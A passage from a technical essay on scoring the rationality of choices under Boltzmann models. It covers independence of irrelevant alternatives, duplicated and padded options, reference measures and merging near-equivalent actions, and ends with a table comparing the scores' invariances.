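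Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* sets out the standard counterexample, in which travellers choose between a car and a bus with equal travel times. The model gives each a probability of 1/2. If we list red buses and blue buses separately, the car's probability falls to 1/3, although nobody has gained a new way to travel. In Gérard Debreu's original example, which *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells, a buyer chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording with odds of 3 to 2. Adding a second, equally appealing Beethoven recording cuts the probability of Debussy from 3/5 to 3/7, so the buyer is now more likely to choose Beethoven.

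On the drinks machine, a player with a β of 1.386 is four times as likely to choose tea as any one coffee button, however many there are. Adding a second coffee button should therefore reduce her probability of getting tea from 0.8 to 2/3. If she still gets tea 80 per cent of the time, her fitted β will be higher than 1.386.

Whether she deserves the higher score depends on how she makes mistakes. If each wrong button is another chance for her finger to slip, staying at 80 per cent takes more care. If she sometimes forgets which drink she likes, the extra button doesn't make staying at 80 per cent any harder.

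Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how people respond to near-duplicates by asking online participants to choose a path around an obstacle in a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first and just as long. Under IIA, 23 per cent of this group should have gone left, but 41 per cent did. The group had only 37 people, which gives a rough 95 per cent interval of 25 to 57 per cent, so the result counts against IIA but can't show whether people merged the right-hand paths completely. If the true figure is 41 per cent, people treated the three right-hand paths as about 1.3 options.

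Someone who groups options can score as rational by accident. Suppose a person tosses a coin between left and right, and V gives 1 to the single path on the left and 0 to each of the three on the right. He goes left half the time. If he chose uniformly among the four paths, he would go left a quarter of the time, so his β is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 even though he ignores V.

The same counting can reverse a preference inferred from choices. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies the reward models that AI developers fit to people's choices between chatbot replies, usually assuming Boltzmann choice. When each query offers one short reply from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4, the fitted model can score GPT-3.5's replies higher even if a large majority of people prefer GPT-4's. If 70 per cent of people pick a GPT-4 reply and divide evenly among the three, each gets about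 23 per cent, against 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 reply. More than 75 per cent would have to pick a GPT-4 reply for the model to score GPT-4's replies higher.

### When independence suits an agent's design

An engineer may want an artificial agent to satisfy IIA even if people violate it. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), Pitis asks when that makes sense.

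His first condition is that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference d between their values, so we can write this ratio as ψ(d). With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). If better actions must also be more likely, only an exponential function satisfies this equation, and the agent has to use a Boltzmann distribution with some positive β. With two actions, any rule based on the difference in value meets the condition, so Example A alone gives no reason to prefer Boltzmann choice.

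Engineers can therefore add or remove actions without changing the agent's relative preferences among the others. The "ε-greedy" rule from the CliffWorld experiment, a common alternative that makes a fraction ε of choices at random, lacks this property. With ε = 0.3 and two actions, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, a ratio of 5.7. Adding a third, poor action changes the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, a ratio of 8.

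Under Pitis's second condition, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu of actions would lose if that action were removed. With his other assumptions, this makes the menu worth (1/β) ln Σ exp(βV(y)), the largest attainable free utility. He interprets the entropy term in free utility as the value of being able to choose.

This is hard to accept for duplicate actions. At β = 1, a machine with one tea button is worth 1 and a machine with two identical tea buttons is worth 1.693, so the agent would give up more than half the value of a cup of tea to get the second button.

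Pitis calls the second condition a strong assumption and says that IIA fails for similar actions. His example is a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of the same message. Boltzmann choice gives that message about 91 per cent of the probability and the other reply 9 per cent. IIA is more likely to hold for a set of separate software tools than for a set of sentences.

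He also suggests testing whether the logarithm of two actions' probability ratio changes when other actions are added or removed. Anyone who fits one β across several lists should run this test first. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), for example, applies a single sensitivity parameter to language models' choices among different subsets of alternatives, an approach that relies on IIA.

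### Choosing the reference measure

One way to address these problems is to specify what counts as unskilled choice. We give each action a reference weight μ(y), where the weights sum to one, and replace the uniform distribution in each score with μ. The fitted distributions become proportional to μ(y) exp(βV(y)), the baseline for normalised gain becomes the average of V under μ, and MEG becomes KL(q‖μ). With a second coffee button and weights of (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), β returns to 1.386, MEG to 0.193 and the gain to 0.6. All three scores keep their invariances.

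Uniform weights are an assumption too. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) studies softmax choice with built-in biases towards some alternatives, and proves that this rule reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann form only if all the alternatives are equally favoured at the start.

We could get almost any score by choosing a convenient μ. With weights of (0.9, 0.1) for tea and coffee, the player who gets tea 80 per cent of the time has a β of −0.811. The weights therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on the behaviour we are scoring, such as a record of how newcomers use the machine.

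When actions are continuous, there is no list to count, so we have to choose μ. Suppose a driver can pick any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and speeds above 5 have utility 1 while the rest have utility 0. If μ is uniform over speeds, half of it lies above 5. If μ is uniform over kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, three quarters of it does. A driver who exceeds 5 in 80 per cent of trips has a β of 1.386 by the first measure and 0.288 by the second. Pitis points out that Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used training algorithm, uses the uniform measure in whatever coordinates its designer chose for the actions.

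### Merging equivalent actions

Another reply is to list each kind of action once. Merging the two coffee buttons returns every score, including the percentile, to its original value. But a rule that merges only exactly equivalent actions fails when actions are nearly equivalent. If one button's coffee is better by 0.01, the rule counts the buttons as separate actions and β rises from 1.386 to about 2.08.

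Nested logit, the usual remedy in economics, groups similar actions and applies one β between groups and a higher one within them. For Pitis's 11 replies, if the β within groups is ten times the β between them, the paraphrased message gets 56 per cent of the probability instead of 91. But we then have two values of β to estimate, and we can't estimate the one within a group from choices between identical coffee buttons, because every value predicts an even split.

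Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for weights that treat near-copies smoothly. Their main application is AI benchmarks, where several similar tasks can dominate an average. Ideally, symmetrically placed items would get equal weight, near-copies would get nearly equal weight, and a tight cluster would get about the same total weight as a single item in its place, but they show that no weighting can do all three.

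Berriaud and Wattenhofer's counterexample has one item far away from a cluster of three, which together get half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. These weights stay unequal even when the cluster is so small that its three items are almost identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore relax the requirement on totals and ask only that a new copy leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged. Their method also needs someone to supply a measure of distance between items.

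Difference in utility is not a suitable measure of distance between actions. Suppose one key in ten opens a door. The nine wrong keys are equally useless, but merging them into one action would make finding the right key as easy as calling a coin toss. A player who picks the right key half the time would then score a β of 0, whereas counting the keys separately gives ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The distance should depend on whether the player has to tell the actions apart to do well. She has to distinguish the right key from each of the others, but the two coffee buttons can share one label.

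### Counting avoided options as skill

In the key example, it seems right that a longer list gives a higher score. A player who finds the right key 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 1.363 with ten keys and 0.193 with two, and she is much less likely to achieve that success rate by chance when there are ten. MacDermott and colleagues defend this growth in MEG because a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

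The weakness of this reply is that an observer can pad the list. Adding 98 shock buttons to the original machine raises the player's MEG from 0.193 to 4.105. Nearly all of the increase comes from avoiding shocks, and the coin-tosser, who also avoids them, scores 3.91. The high scores may be useful evidence that neither player is pressing buttons blindly, but they are poor evidence of how well either chooses between tea and coffee.

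The reference measure should weight an avoided option by how likely an unskilled player would be to take it. Suppose newcomers press a single shock button 1 per cent of the time and otherwise divide their presses evenly between tea and coffee. With those weights, the usual tea-drinker's MEG is 0.203, slightly above the original 0.193. Her normalised gain still rises from 0.6 to 0.867, because even a 1 per cent weight on the shock's payoff of −100 greatly lowers the average. A sensible reference measure therefore doesn't stop one extreme payoff from distorting normalised gain.

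### The scores side by side

In the table below, the baselines and reference measures are uniform unless stated otherwise, "fixed β" means the observer sets β in advance, and n is the number of listed actions. The bad option is worse than all the others, and the player never takes it.

| Score | Change of offset | Change of unit | Distinguishes V from −V | Duplicated actions | Added bad option | Range | Comparing environments |
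|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Changes | Changes | Yes | Same | Same | Any number | Needs a shared zero and unit |
| Ratio to best | Changes | Same | Only with a true zero | Same | Same | At most 1 if utilities are positive | Needs a true zero |
| Regret | Same | Changes | Yes | Same | Same | 0 (best) upwards | Needs a shared unit |
| Normalised gain, uniform baseline | Same | Same | Yes | Changes | Changes, often greatly | 1 or less | Needs comparable lists |
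| Normalised gain, worst-action baseline | Same | Same | Yes | Same | Changes, often greatly | 0 to 1 | Needs comparable worst actions |
| Share of mixed strategies that do better | Same | Same | Yes | Changes | Changes | 0 (best) to 1 | Needs comparable lists |
| Entropy | Same | Same | No | Changes if the player uses several copies | Same | 0 to ln n | Compares predictability only |
| Free utility, fixed β | Changes | Changes | Yes | Changes if the player uses several copies | Same | Any number | Needs a shared zero, unit and β |
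| Free-utility gap, fixed β | Same | Changes | Yes | Changes | Changes, but little if disastrous | 0 (best fit) upwards | Needs a shared unit and β, and comparable lists |
| KL rationality | Same | Changes | Yes | Changes | Changes, but little if disastrous and β was well above 0 | −∞ to ∞ | Needs a shared unit and comparable lists |
| β times range or standard deviation | Same | Same | Yes | Changes | Changes, often greatly | −∞ to ∞ | Needs comparable lists |
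| MEG | Same | Same | No | Changes | Changes, by a limited amount | 0 to ln n | Needs comparable lists |
| Signed MEG | Same | Same | Yes | Changes | Changes, and can switch sign | −ln n to ln n | Needs comparable lists |
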